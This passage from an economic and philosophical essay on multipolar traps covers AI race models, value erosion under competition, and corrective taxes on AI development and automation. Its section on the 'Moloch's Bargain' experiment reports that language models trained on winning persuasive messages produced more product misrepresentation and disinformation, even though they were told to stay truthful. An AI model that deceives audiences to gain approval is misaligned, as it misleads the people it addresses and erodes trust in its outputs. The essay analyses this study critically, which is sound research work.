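At a value of 30, inside the suicide region, a player that expects its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −8.4 by deploying. The players in this region are therefore in an assurance game, where each races only if it expects the other to. Greater damage would also turn the prisoner's dilemma at a value of 50 into an assurance game. If the damage were 200, deploying alone at that value would yield −14 instead of 6.

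Different beliefs about safety can make the race worse. Suppose the winner takes everything, an unsafe AI would do damage of 100, and a player thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's only with probability 0.7. Deploying first then seems to the player to lower the expected damage by 10. This equals the cost of deployment, so the player prefers to lead however little the AI is worth. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the damage, so those most worried about a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race.

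In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a different model and find a similar region, which depends on the number of companies. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and as more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they race even though reaching general AI has a negative expected value for them. Asked why, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, "Because other firms are racing." In this model, a company that credibly commits to slowing down can lead its rivals to do the same, and all of them may gain.

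### Sharing the prize

If racing comes from the gap between first and second place, one remedy is to narrow the gap. In Tan's model, the suicide region closes when the follower's share reaches

*S** = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

In the worked case this is 20/50, or 40 percent. Both thresholds are then 62.5, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together.

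Tan connects this result with the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under such a clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The original purpose was to spread the benefits of AI across humanity, but by Tan's calculation the clause would stop a race only if the money went to the runner-up. Suppose that the winner keeps 60 percent, its rival gets 10 percent and the public gets 30 percent. The preemption threshold rises from 15.6 to 25, so the players wait somewhat longer, but the survival threshold rises to 62.5 and the region stays open.

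Sharing the prize could also give the losers too much. If the follower received half, each player would prefer the other to bear the cost of deployment, even if the AI were perfectly safe. The losers also have to believe that the winner will pay. A company is subject to courts, but a state that had gained a decisive military advantage from AI could refuse. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) instead proposes to close the region by using fees on cooperation between developers to pay for safety research.

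### Does the winner take all?

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, reasoning that the first general AI would improve itself and come to dominate every field. The present market is less lopsided. Several American developers were still competing when their heads endorsed pacing in September 2026, so no leader had yet driven the others out. But this is weak evidence about the future, because a market can have several profitable companies until one makes a breakthrough that the others can't match. The gaps between companies' internal models may also be larger than those between their released ones.

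*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists reasons to expect an advantage from being first. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with a better internal model can use it to write code and so build the next model faster. And customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. A lead might grow for these reasons, but they don't establish how large or lasting it would be. Data on how quickly followers match a leader's new abilities would be more informative than market shares, since a company may keep its customers long after its rivals have caught up.

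In their own model, coming second is still worth something. Two companies choose whether to release an AI system now or test it first, and a company can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. A large first-mover advantage can make both release too early, but each may also wait too long, hoping to learn from what happens to the other's product. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome shifts from a race to the bottom to too little early release, and finally to neither company releasing early, the outcome they would have chosen together. Danger deters companies here, unlike in Tan's model, because a company is liable for the harm its own system does and can avoid that liability by waiting.

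### Rank and the reduction thesis

A race for rank creates an externality in the reduction thesis's sense. In Tullock's contest, the last dollar a rival spends raises its expected winnings by a dollar. Since the prize is fixed, that gain comes entirely from the other rivals' expected winnings, so the social cost of the last dollar is twice its private cost. Spending in a pure contest only transfers expected winnings, whereas when a falling price moves money from one party to another, the seller gains by supplying something that buyers want.

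So competition for rank doesn't require a new kind of market failure, and it doesn't refute premise (2). But to diagnose such a race, we need to know how much more first place is worth than second, and the fish farmers' lake has no counterpart to that gap. The gap also suggests a different kind of remedy, since a government can reduce the competitors' spending by making the prizes more equal as well as by charging for the spending.

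Sharing the prize wouldn't remove every danger of an AI race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team chooses complete safety when enmity is zero and nobody knows any team's capability, because the only drawback of safety in that model is a lower chance of winning. Real companies also save money by skipping tests, so a company that didn't care who came first could still take too many risks with other people's lives.

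## Values lost through competition, and whether fixed preferences can measure the loss

The head of an AI company who cuts safety tests to keep up with a rival may regret every cut. In principle, an economist can measure that regret in money by asking what the executive would pay to restore the tests. But competition can also leave nobody who regrets the loss, because the people who cared are gone or no longer care.

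In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) starts with the common worry that companies in a race will trade safety for performance. He argues that they have the same reason to trade away any other value that slows them down, and calls this wider process value erosion. His present-day examples of such values are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) adds that Mark Zuckerberg prepared to tell the US Congress that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

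### Sacrifice, selection and changes of taste

Value erosion covers three processes. In a *sacrifice*, people keep a value but competition keeps them from acting on it, like Alexander's garment maker who would like to pay better wages. In *selection*, those who act on the value die, go out of business or become a shrinking minority, like his artistic rats. In a *change of taste*, people stop holding the value. All three could happen to caution at an AI company. Its managers might cut tests reluctantly, its most careful researchers might resign, and new staff might never come to see long testing as normal.

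Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, draws similar distinctions and gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Those who took up farming under pressure made a sacrifice, but descendants who had never lived as hunter-gatherers may not have missed that life.

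Selection doesn't require anyone to change their mind, and it can work on tiny differences. Suppose that artistic rats start as 99 percent of the island's population and leave 1 percent fewer descendants per generation than the others. After *t* generations, the ratio of artists to non-artists is

99 × 0.99^*t*.

The artists are down to half the population after about 457 generations and to 1 percent after about 914.

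George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from changes of taste. Let *z* be how much someone values a thing, *w* the number of successors they have, *w̄* the average of *w*, and Δ*z* the difference between their successors' valuation and their own. From one generation to the next,

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

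The covariance term measures selection, and it is negative if people who hold the value have fewer successors. The other term is negative if successors care less about the value than the people they replace did.

Suppose ten people own furniture workshops. Five value carving ornaments at $100 a week and five at nothing, so the average is $50. The carvers have an average of 0.8 successors each and the others 1.2, and the carvers' successors value carving at $80. The new average is $32. Selection accounts for $10 of the $18 fall, and the change of taste for $8. Subsidies that kept carvers in business would address the selection, and better teaching would address the change of taste. A sacrifice doesn't appear in the equation, because people who reluctantly stop carving value it as much as before.

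### One loss, judged twice

Now suppose only two workshops serve a town. Each owner can spend spare hours carving ornaments, which customers won't pay extra for, or making more chairs. If both carve, each earns $500 a week, and if neither does, each earns $520. If only one stops carving, that owner takes many of the other's customers and earns $700, while the other earns $250. Suppose also that customers are equally well off in every case, so only the owners' welfare is at stake.

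If each owner values carving at $100 a week, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B carves | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A carves** | 600, 600 | 350, 700 |
| **A stops** | 700, 350 | 520, 520 |

Both owners stop carving, and each is $80 a week worse off than if both had continued. Ordinary welfare economics can account for this loss, because the equilibrium is inefficient by the owners' own valuations, and each would pay up to $80 a week for an agreement that bound them both.

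Thirty years later, the workshops belong to successors who never learned to carve. The table shows how the measured loss changes as the taste for carving fades.

| Weekly value of carving to an owner | Each owner's welfare if both carve | If neither carves | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $600 | $520 | $80 |
| $50 | $550 | $520 | $30 |
| $20 | $520 | $520 | $0 |
| $0 | $500 | $520 | A gain of $20 |

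The workshops produce the same plain chairs in every case where neither owner carves, but the loss shrinks and then becomes a gain. By the successors' standards the outcome is efficient, and they aren't in a trap.

Selection can produce the same result without any change of taste. An owner who valued carving at $300 would keep carving whatever the rival did. But if that owner needs $300 a week to live and earns $250, the workshop closes, and the next owner may not care for ornaments. Economists would count the bankrupt owner's loss like any other. When selection works through births, however, there may be nobody who is worse off. The Pareto criterion compares how the same individuals fare in two situations, and if the island's rats had kept their art, different rats would have been born.

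This creates a problem for premise (1) of the reduction thesis, that every multipolar trap is an inefficient equilibrium. The workshops' equilibrium is inefficient when judged by the first owners' preferences, but efficient when judged by their successors'. A defender can reply that we should use the preferences of the people who entered the trap, since their loss was real and an economist could have measured it at the time. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the definition of efficiency, which gives no reason to rank the first owners' preferences above their successors'.

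### Bostrom's uninhabited society

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes a more extreme case in *The Future of Human Evolution*. People can run copies of their minds on computers, and these uploads can buy mental functions from specialists instead of keeping their own. Different companies might do an upload's arithmetic, put its thoughts into words, and make decisions about its personal life. Uploads that did everything themselves would lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a hugely productive economy without a single conscious being in it. In a milder scenario, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive labor, because humor, art and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

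Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He wants to weaken the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so before. He also considers whether art and play might survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail, but thinks advanced beings could prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them.

The uninhabited economy is perhaps the best evidence that a multipolar trap can involve more than inefficiency. An economist who inferred preferences only from behavior might find that no program could get more of what it sought without leaving another with less. The economy would then be efficient, even though nobody would be there to benefit from it.

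Bostrom thinks a world could be a disaster even if it still contained fulfilled people. They might keep their numbers and property while faster-growing competitors came to control almost everything else. Nobody would have to be worse off than before, so the outcome may not be inefficient. Bostrom objects that the competitors would use up space and materials that others could have used to live worthwhile lives.

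He anticipates the reply that people who value such lives will spend their money on preserving them, and gives three reasons why that may not be enough. More powerful agents may steal from them or persuade governments to do so. Their values, or their descendants', may change. And the survival of fulfilling ways of life is a public good. Economists have long studied theft and public goods, so of the three reasons, only changing values causes trouble for the reduction thesis.

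The workshops show how far the public-goods analysis can go. If the first owners wanted carving to continue after their deaths, they could leave money to pay for it. Their successors each lose $20 a week if both carve, which comes to $2,080 a year between them. A fund of $52,000 earning 4 percent interest could cover that loss under a contract that bound both successors. If many townspeople wanted the carving to continue, each might wait for the others to contribute, as Olson would expect. But the fund would buy ornaments from people who didn't enjoy making them. If the first owners cared about the enjoyment, they would have to pay for lessons, which might not work.

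Bostrom suggests taxing uploads that outsource their mental functions and subsidizing those that don't. Economists also propose such taxes, but a Pigouvian tax equals the marginal harm an activity does, whereas Bostrom's would be as high as necessary for a certain kind of being to flourish. He thinks only a single authority with no outside competitors could sustain this policy, since any lesser power that tried it would fall behind its rivals.

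### How economists have handled changing tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed to explain behavior without assuming that tastes change. They argued that people produce their own enjoyment of music from time, recordings and the experience they have built up. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of the next hour and so listens more, although their underlying taste is the same as everyone else's.

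On this view, the successors still have the taste for carving and lack only the skill. If both learned to carve and agreed to do it, each would be $80 a week better off, minus the cost of learning. Stigler and Becker's approach therefore lets us measure the loss behind what looks like a change of taste. The approach is plausible for music and crafts but less so for values such as honesty, and we have little reason to think that artificial minds edited for efficiency would share our underlying tastes.

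*Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes* (1953–54), by John Harsanyi, considers how to judge economic changes when tastes also change. A cautious rule is to call a change an improvement only if it is better by both the old tastes and the new. The end of carving doesn't qualify, because the first owners lose by it and the successors gain. It would have qualified if each workshop's income had risen above $600. In later work, Harsanyi allows more comparisons by asking whether an observer would rather have one person's situation and tastes or another's. This method can rank even the two populations of rats, but observers may disagree about the ranking.

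Herbert Gintis argued in 1974, with education as his main example, that schools and workplaces help form the preferences by which economists then judge them. An economy deserves little credit for satisfying people it has taught to want what it supplies. Gintis's argument is a reason to distrust the successors' contentment, but it doesn't measure how much they have lost.

Carl Christian von Weizsäcker looked for a way to rank situations that would still hold when people's tastes change. He called preferences adaptive if people tend to become attached to whatever situation they are in, so that if they would choose a new situation over their present one, they will still prefer it after getting used to it. He showed that if preferences are adaptive, a series of changes that people prefer by their tastes at the time never leads back to its starting point, so the situations it connects can be ranked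 consistently.

The first owners wouldn't welcome the end of carving, and their successors wouldn't welcome its return, so people wouldn't welcome a single step in either direction. But von Weizsäcker's idea suggests a way to tell a trap from ordinary progress. People who gave up letters for telephones mostly welcomed the change and then got used to it. In a multipolar trap, people make a change they don't welcome as a group, then get used to it. To apply this test, someone has to record what people want before their tastes change.

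In 1998, Samuel Bowles surveyed how markets shape preferences. When strangers trade once and never meet again, for instance, a reputation for generosity earns them little. Such explanations help predict which values competition will weaken, but they don't show whether the old values are better than the new. They give the reduction thesis some support. If markets make people less honest, everyone who deals with those people is worse off, which is an ordinary externality, but the successors' indifference to carving harms nobody else.

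The remaining approaches don't rely on preferences. Objective-list theories of welfare hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Another approach is to judge a life by how the person living it feels. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging an emulated worker's life by how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. If the worker enjoys the work, the life could be good, judged by the worker's own feelings.

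| Standard | Were the workshops better with carving? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| First owners' tastes | Yes, by $80 per owner | Why their tastes should still count |
| Successors' tastes | No, worse by $20 per owner | Whether competition produced those tastes |
| Old and new tastes must agree | No ranking | Any case where the tastes conflict |
| Stable tastes, different skills | Yes, if learning to carve is cheap enough | How to judge beings with other tastes |
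| Series of welcome changes | No ranking by a single step | Cases that no such series connects |
| Felt happiness | Only if carving made the owners happier | Whether anything besides feelings matters |
| Objective list | Yes, if carving is worth over $20 a week | What belongs on the list and how much it counts |

The uninhabited economy is bad by the standard of happiness or of an objective list of goods, because no one is there to have feelings, friendships or achievements. Economists and philosophers can therefore explain what is wrong with it without the concept of a multipolar trap. But they have to decide what makes a life go well, which the concept of efficiency was meant to let them avoid. The reduction thesis can cover changes of taste and selection only if "market failure" includes judgments about what makes a life go well.

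### Experiments on markets and morals

Whether competition changes people's values is a separate question, and the best-known experiment on it has not held up well. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people earn money by allowing a laboratory mouse to be killed. When people decided alone, 45.9 percent accepted €10. In markets where buyers and sellers bargained over the price, 75.9 percent were willing to let the mouse die for that amount. Falk and Szech took this as evidence that markets erode moral values.

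However, the people who decided alone did so once, while those in the markets decided repeatedly. Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, reproduced the main result and then added treatments to separate the effect of markets from that of repetition. They found that repetition was responsible for the difference, which disappeared when people decided repeatedly in both settings. In an earlier version of the paper, Bartling and colleagues concluded that neither their own data nor Falk and Szech's support the claim that markets erode moral values.

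Even without this problem, the original result would have been hard to interpret. Someone who lets a mouse die for €10 may still think it wrong, in which case they have sacrificed something they value for money without their preferences changing. Falk and Szech also observed prices falling as trading went on, but prices can fall because sellers undercut one another, even if everyone cares about mice as much as before.

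Batu El and James Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested language models instead of people. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A third model simulated twenty people, who chose between the messages in each pair. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A fourth model checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after the training that included comments.

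| Behavior | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, mostly from a low level. In the tenth, Llama's social media disinformation fell by more than a quarter. The paper's abstract makes the link between sales and misrepresentation look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3-point sales advantage with a 14.0 percent increase in misrepresentation from a different version of the training. The version that gave Llama the 6.3-point advantage increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent, while the version with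 the 14.0 percent increase gave it a 5.9-point advantage.

El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. So the gain in persuasiveness held for people as well as simulated customers.

Training that keeps winning messages and discards the others resembles selection, and it made most kinds of harmful content more common even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. But the experiment compared trained models with untrained ones. As with the mice, there was no comparison between competition and its absence, so the results don't show whether competition was the cause. Both messages in each pair came from the same model, and a monopolist that trained a model to please customers might get similar results.

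### Is competition strong enough?

Critics of Alexander's essay point out that competition has left much intact. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, goes through the essay's fourteen examples. Most employers pay more than the legal minimum, most countries spend a moderate share of their income on defense, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Mowshowitz argues that people who expect every value to disappear are imagining perfect competition, with many identical sellers, free entry and fully informed buyers, and that this is rare. He suspects that people who do give up everything for success mostly want others to see them do it, though he admits that he hasn't yet justified this claim.

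The workshop example supports his main point. Suppose that loyal customers soften the competition, so that an owner who carves alone earns $450 instead of $250 and one who stops alone earns $560 instead of $700. An owner who values carving at $100 is now better off carving, whether or not the other owner does, and the trap disappears without any agreement. But an owner who values carving at $30 still stops. Weak competition protects the values that people hold strongly enough to accept a lower income for, but other values can still disappear.

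Nintil relies more on human decency, and suggests that Alexander's problems look much smaller if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. Taken literally, that isn't enough to keep the owners in the original example carving. If each owner values a dollar of the other's welfare at 5 cents, one who stops while the other carves gains $100 and counts the other's $250 loss as only $12.50. An owner would have to value the other's dollar at 40 cents or more to keep carving.

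But Nintil also argues that people who care a little about one another will set up rules and contracts, which may take much less altruism than making the sacrifice alone. Companies have to satisfy workers as well as customers, so a firm that demands too much of its workers will run out of people willing to work there. Nintil cites studies that found no race to the bottom in pollution control. Unlike evolution, people can also foresee a trap and change the rules to avoid it.

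These replies work better against sacrifices than against slow selection. If a generation lasts 25 years, a 1 percent disadvantage takes more than 11,000 years to reduce the artists from 99 percent of the population to half. The art around us shows that selection against it hasn't been both strong and long-lasting, but a weak disadvantage could easily have gone unnoticed. Bostrom thinks that a population of uploads could double in days or less. If they copied themselves once a day, the same disadvantage would reduce the artists to half in about 15 months.

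Mowshowitz notes that foragers never completely died out. Assadi suggests that some islanders, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them until navigation improved. Isolation protected them from competition, but people whose rivals can reach them may not have that protection.

Assadi also questions whether the present is typical. Countries can afford costly choices, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, because people now live far above subsistence. Technology also changes too quickly for any one set of practices to displace all the others. If growth and innovation eventually slow, selection would have more time to eliminate less competitive practices.

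Dafoe gives a more specific reason why good trends might end. After the industrial revolution, machines made human labor more productive, and countries with educated, free citizens became richer and stronger, so competition rewarded governments for treating people well. That reward may disappear if AI replaces more human labor than it assists and governments depend less on their citizens' support.

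The critics concede a good deal about advanced AI. Mowshowitz says that his reassurance wouldn't hold against artificial general intelligence. Nintil leaves the problems of emulated minds and superintelligence unsolved, though it suggests that laws could restrain emulated people as they restrain everyone else. The dispute is therefore mostly about how long present conditions will last. Dafoe thinks that gradual value erosion might be easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but that people might not pay attention until the new values were entrenched.

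## Corrective taxes and liability

Most of the harm feared from an AI race would fall on people who object to it now, so nobody has to guess what later generations ought to have wanted. According to premise (3) of the reduction thesis, known remedies work for this kind of harm. The standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge on an activity equal to the marginal harm it does to others.

On the fish farmers' lake, a farm without a filter costs the other farms $999 a month, so the corrective tax is $999 a month. Each farmer can then either spend $300 on a filter or lose $1 to their own waste and pay $999 in tax. All thousand buy filters, nobody pays the tax, and each farm earns $700 instead of nothing. The government doesn't need to know what a filter costs, because farmers will buy one only if it costs less than the harm it prevents.

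A tax on racing would also work in the two developers' prisoner's dilemma. Racing always raises the racer's payoff by 1 and lowers the rival's by 3. Any tax above 1 makes pacing the better choice, so neither developer ends up paying it.

To set such a tax, officials must be able to measure the activity or something close to it, know roughly how much harm another unit of it does, and have authority over everyone involved. If 500 of the fish farms lay across a border where the tax didn't apply, the taxed farms would earn $200 a month and the untaxed ones $500. A tax on AI developers would face the same problem, because no government can tax them in every country.

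### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies Pigou's reasoning to firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers are also customers, and when they spend less, every firm in the market loses sales. The firm that laid them off keeps all the savings but bears only part of the loss.

In the model, *N* identical firms each choose what share *α* of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI, and removes *ℓ* of spending from the market. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, at an extra cost of *kα*. A firm deciding alone counts only its own share of the lost spending, so it stops where

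*kα* = *s* − *ℓ*/*N*.

If the firms decided together, they would count all of it and stop where

*kα* = *s* − *ℓ*.

Suppose that the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.30, so *s* is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost wages and would have spent half of the rest in this market, so *ℓ* is 0.35. With seven firms and *k* equal to 1, each firm loses only 0.05 of its own revenue per automated job. It therefore automates 65 percent of its jobs, although all seven would earn more at 35 percent. The right tax per automated job is the part of the loss that falls on rivals,

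*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) = 0.30,

and it brings automation down to 35 percent.

The firms may not welcome this tax. Compared with no automation, each earns an extra 0.016 per job in the untaxed equilibrium and would earn an extra 0.061 at the joint optimum. But if the government keeps the tax revenue, each earns 0.044 less per job than with no automation. The firms gain only if the government returns the revenue to them in a way that doesn't depend on how much they automate.

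Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare the tax with five other remedies. The table applies their formulas to the same seven firms.

| Remedy | Example | Share automated | Joint optimum | Does it remove the excess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Workers recover 65% of lost wages | 67.5% | 52.5% | Partly |
| Universal basic income | Any amount | 65% | 35% | No |
| Tax on profits | Any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% | No |
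| Worker ownership | Workers receive all the profits | 61% | 35% | Partly |
| Agreement between firms | Four of the seven join | 50% for members, 65% for others | 35% | No, unless all seven join and comply |
| Automation tax | 0.30 per automated job | 35% | 35% | Yes |

A basic income and a profits tax change a firm's profits, but not whether automating one more job would increase them. A firm that keeps 70 percent of its profits still does best by maximizing the total. Retraining narrows the gap by making layoffs less harmful, even though firms then automate slightly more. Agreements between firms are fragile because the firms face a prisoner's dilemma.

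The abstract of the paper's March 2026 version states that only a Pigouvian tax can eliminate the excess. A November revision claims only that the other remedies need not eliminate it. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) also shows that a permanent tax may be unnecessary. It changes the firms' costs so that a firm profits from keeping workers if enough other firms do the same, and a temporary transfer between firms is then enough.

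More capable AI makes the problem worse in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. If an automated job also produces more than one done by a person, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating further. These gains cancel out when every firm does this, and a tax of 0.30 is then too low.

### What buyers gain

The lost spending harms firms by lowering the price of their product. Output in the basic model is fixed, so when customers have less money, the price falls until all the goods are sold. This is a pecuniary externality, and the revenue that firms lose is money that buyers save.

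Suppose that each of the seven firms makes one unit and that customers from outside the market always spend a total of 10 on the product.

| | 35% automated | 65% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.81 | 1.70 |
| Units bought by outside customers | 5.54 | 5.88 |
| Units bought by the firms' workers | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Workers' total income | 5.29 | 3.82 |
| Firms' total gain from automating | 0.43 | 0.11 |

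Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas correctly conclude that the equilibrium leaves both workers and owners worse off than the joint optimum. But the outside customers are better off, so a tax that reduced automation would not benefit everyone. The firms are in the same position as the two bakers in their price war. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge part of this when discussing AI that raises output, noting that their measure understates consumers' gains from lower prices.

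There may still be too much automation, but for a different reason. If we add up everyone's gains and losses in money, the price changes cancel, leaving the firms' savings, the cost of integrating AI and whatever workers lose when they are laid off. The best amount of automation then depends on how large the workers' loss is.

| Average loss to a worker per job automated | Best share to automate | Tax that achieves it |
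|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | A subsidy of 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 65% | None |
| 0.35 | 35% | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.65 |

In the example, laid-off workers recover 30 percent of a wage of 1, so they lose 0.70 if their free time is worth nothing to them. With a loss that large, even the joint optimum involves far too many layoffs. If most of the workers were about to retire or had other jobs they liked nearly as much, the loss would be close to zero and the firms would be automating slightly too little. A tax of 0.30 is right only if the loss is 0.35. The case for a tax therefore depends mainly on how much workers lose when they are laid off, and much less on the race between firms.

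The firms' lost revenue could be a real waste if prices were slow to fall and goods went unsold, as happens in recessions. But forecasts of AI's effects mostly describe economies in which workers suffer while firms still have customers. ProMarket published a projection that AI would eliminate around 20 million American jobs over the longer term while lowering the overall price level by 7 to 8 percent. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), output grows by 15 percent a year by 2030 while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

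In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas open with examples such as the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. By November, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the bank Goldman Sachs considered the wave of AI layoffs delayed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural vulnerability, not a diagnosis of a present crisis.

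Governments could also start by changing existing taxes. According to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective US tax rate is 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment. Bringing these rates closer together would weaken the incentive to automate without requiring officials to count automated jobs.

### What to tax when the harm is a catastrophe

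Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, examine which of AI's harms a tax could correct. They look for something to tax that officials can check against records and taxpayers can reduce. Data centers' electricity use meets both tests. Ohio already requires large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Without such a rule, other customers may have to pay for power lines built to meet demand that never comes. Faivre and Cen also count higher electricity prices as an externality, but any increase caused only by higher demand is a pecuniary externality.

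A tax works much less well for catastrophic risk, whose probability and expected harm Faivre and Cen call inherently speculative. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and estimates of the chance that one more large training run will cause it range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The right tax on that run is then somewhere between $1 billion and $100 billion.

The government would also have to decide what to tax. Faivre and Cen discuss the first three possibilities below, and the fourth is closer to the danger itself.

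| Tax base | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the units of text that customers pay a model to process | Companies already bill for them | Training, and models used only inside a company |
| Computing power bought from data centers | Covers training as well as use | Companies that own their data centers |
| Data-center electricity | Meters record it | Progress from better chips and methods |
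| Capabilities measured by tests | Closest to the danger | Abilities that the tests don't reveal |

A tax on electricity encourages companies to develop methods that use less of it. That is the purpose of the tax in a town with an overloaded grid, but a developer that reaches the same capability with half the electricity halves its tax bill without making anyone safer. A tax on computing power has a similar flaw, because it charges the same rate for safety experiments as for training a more dangerous model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far capabilities have passed the safety threshold, so a tax that also slows safety research may achieve little. The government could exempt safety research, but companies would then have a reason to label more of their work as safety research.

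Faivre and Cen recommend taxing irreversible harms early in the production of AI instead of charging for each use, because a charge on customers comes too late once a company has, for example, released a powerful model without safeguards. They also see practical advantages in taxes. Tax offices already have auditors, the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, and the revenue could pay for inspectors. Those advantages remain even if nobody can calculate the right rate. They are reasons to raise money for oversight, but they don't show that the tax would slow a race to the right speed.

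### Kapelko's fee on cooperation

Kapelko tries to replace the tax authority with a matchmaker, which would help AI labs share computing power, data and discoveries and charge them a fee for each deal. The labs would pay voluntarily, because finding and supervising a partner themselves would cost more. The matchmaker would spend the fees on safety research until it eliminated the "suicide region", in which companies race even though they expect to lose by doing so.

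A deal makes the labs' AI more valuable, so they deploy it sooner and have less time to make it safe. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected damage from the lost time. Suppose that after *τ* years of safety research the chance that the AI is still unsafe is *e*^(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the rate of learning about safety. If an accident does damage *D* and a deal brings deployment forward by a short time Δ, the fee is about

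*λe*^(−*λτ*)*D*Δ.

If *λ* is 0.32, five years of research give an 80 percent chance of safety, as in Tan's example. If the damage is 100 and a deal saves half a year, the fee is about 3.2.

In Tan's model, however, *D* is the damage to each player, and a Pigouvian fee has to include the damage to everyone else. If the total were 1,000, the fee would be about 32. Two labs whose AIs are worth 30 each would pay that only if working together raised their combined value by more than half. A high fee would prevent harmful deals, but it would also leave the matchmaker with no money for safety research, and it would not apply to a lab that races alone.

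Kapelko proves that the scheme can also fail if too much of the safety research makes AI more capable. Above a critical share, the matchmaker can't close the suicide region before a lab reaches it, however many deals it arranges. Suppose that a year's fees could raise either the rate of safety learning or the growth rate of the AI's value by the same amount. With five years of safety research and the cost, damage and follower's share from Tan's example, Kapelko's formula gives a critical share of about 51 percent if the AI is now worth 5, but only 21 percent if it is worth 10. In a stricter version of the calculation, expanding the scheme far enough is counterproductive if any of the research makes AI more capable.

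Kapelko therefore wants the matchmaker to fund only projects whose results correlate little with models' general abilities. But researchers have not agreed on how to apply this test to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which is a large part of the field.

### Taxes or caps

A government can charge for a dangerous activity or limit its quantity, for example by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on how steeply the gain and the damage from each additional unit change as the activity increases.

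Suppose the government expects that when companies are using *q* units of computing power, another unit is worth 10 − *q* to them. It also expects another unit to do 5 of damage when they are using 5 units, which makes 5 the best level. If it is right, a tax of 5 per unit and a cap of 5 units have the same effect. But suppose another unit is actually worth either 12 − *q* or 8 − *q*, with equal probability, and only the companies know which. They then use either 7 or 3 units under the tax, but 5 under the cap in both cases. The table shows how much worse each policy is, on average, than the best possible choice.

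| Damage from another unit | Loss under a tax of 5 | Loss under a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Rises by 1 with each unit used | 1 | 1 |
| Rises by 2 with each unit used | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 7 when the gain is high, 3 when it is low | 2 | 0 |

The first three rows follow Weitzman's formula. If each extra unit lowers the next unit's gain by *c* and raises its damage by *b*, and *σ*² is the variance of the gain, the tax's average advantage over the cap is

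*σ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

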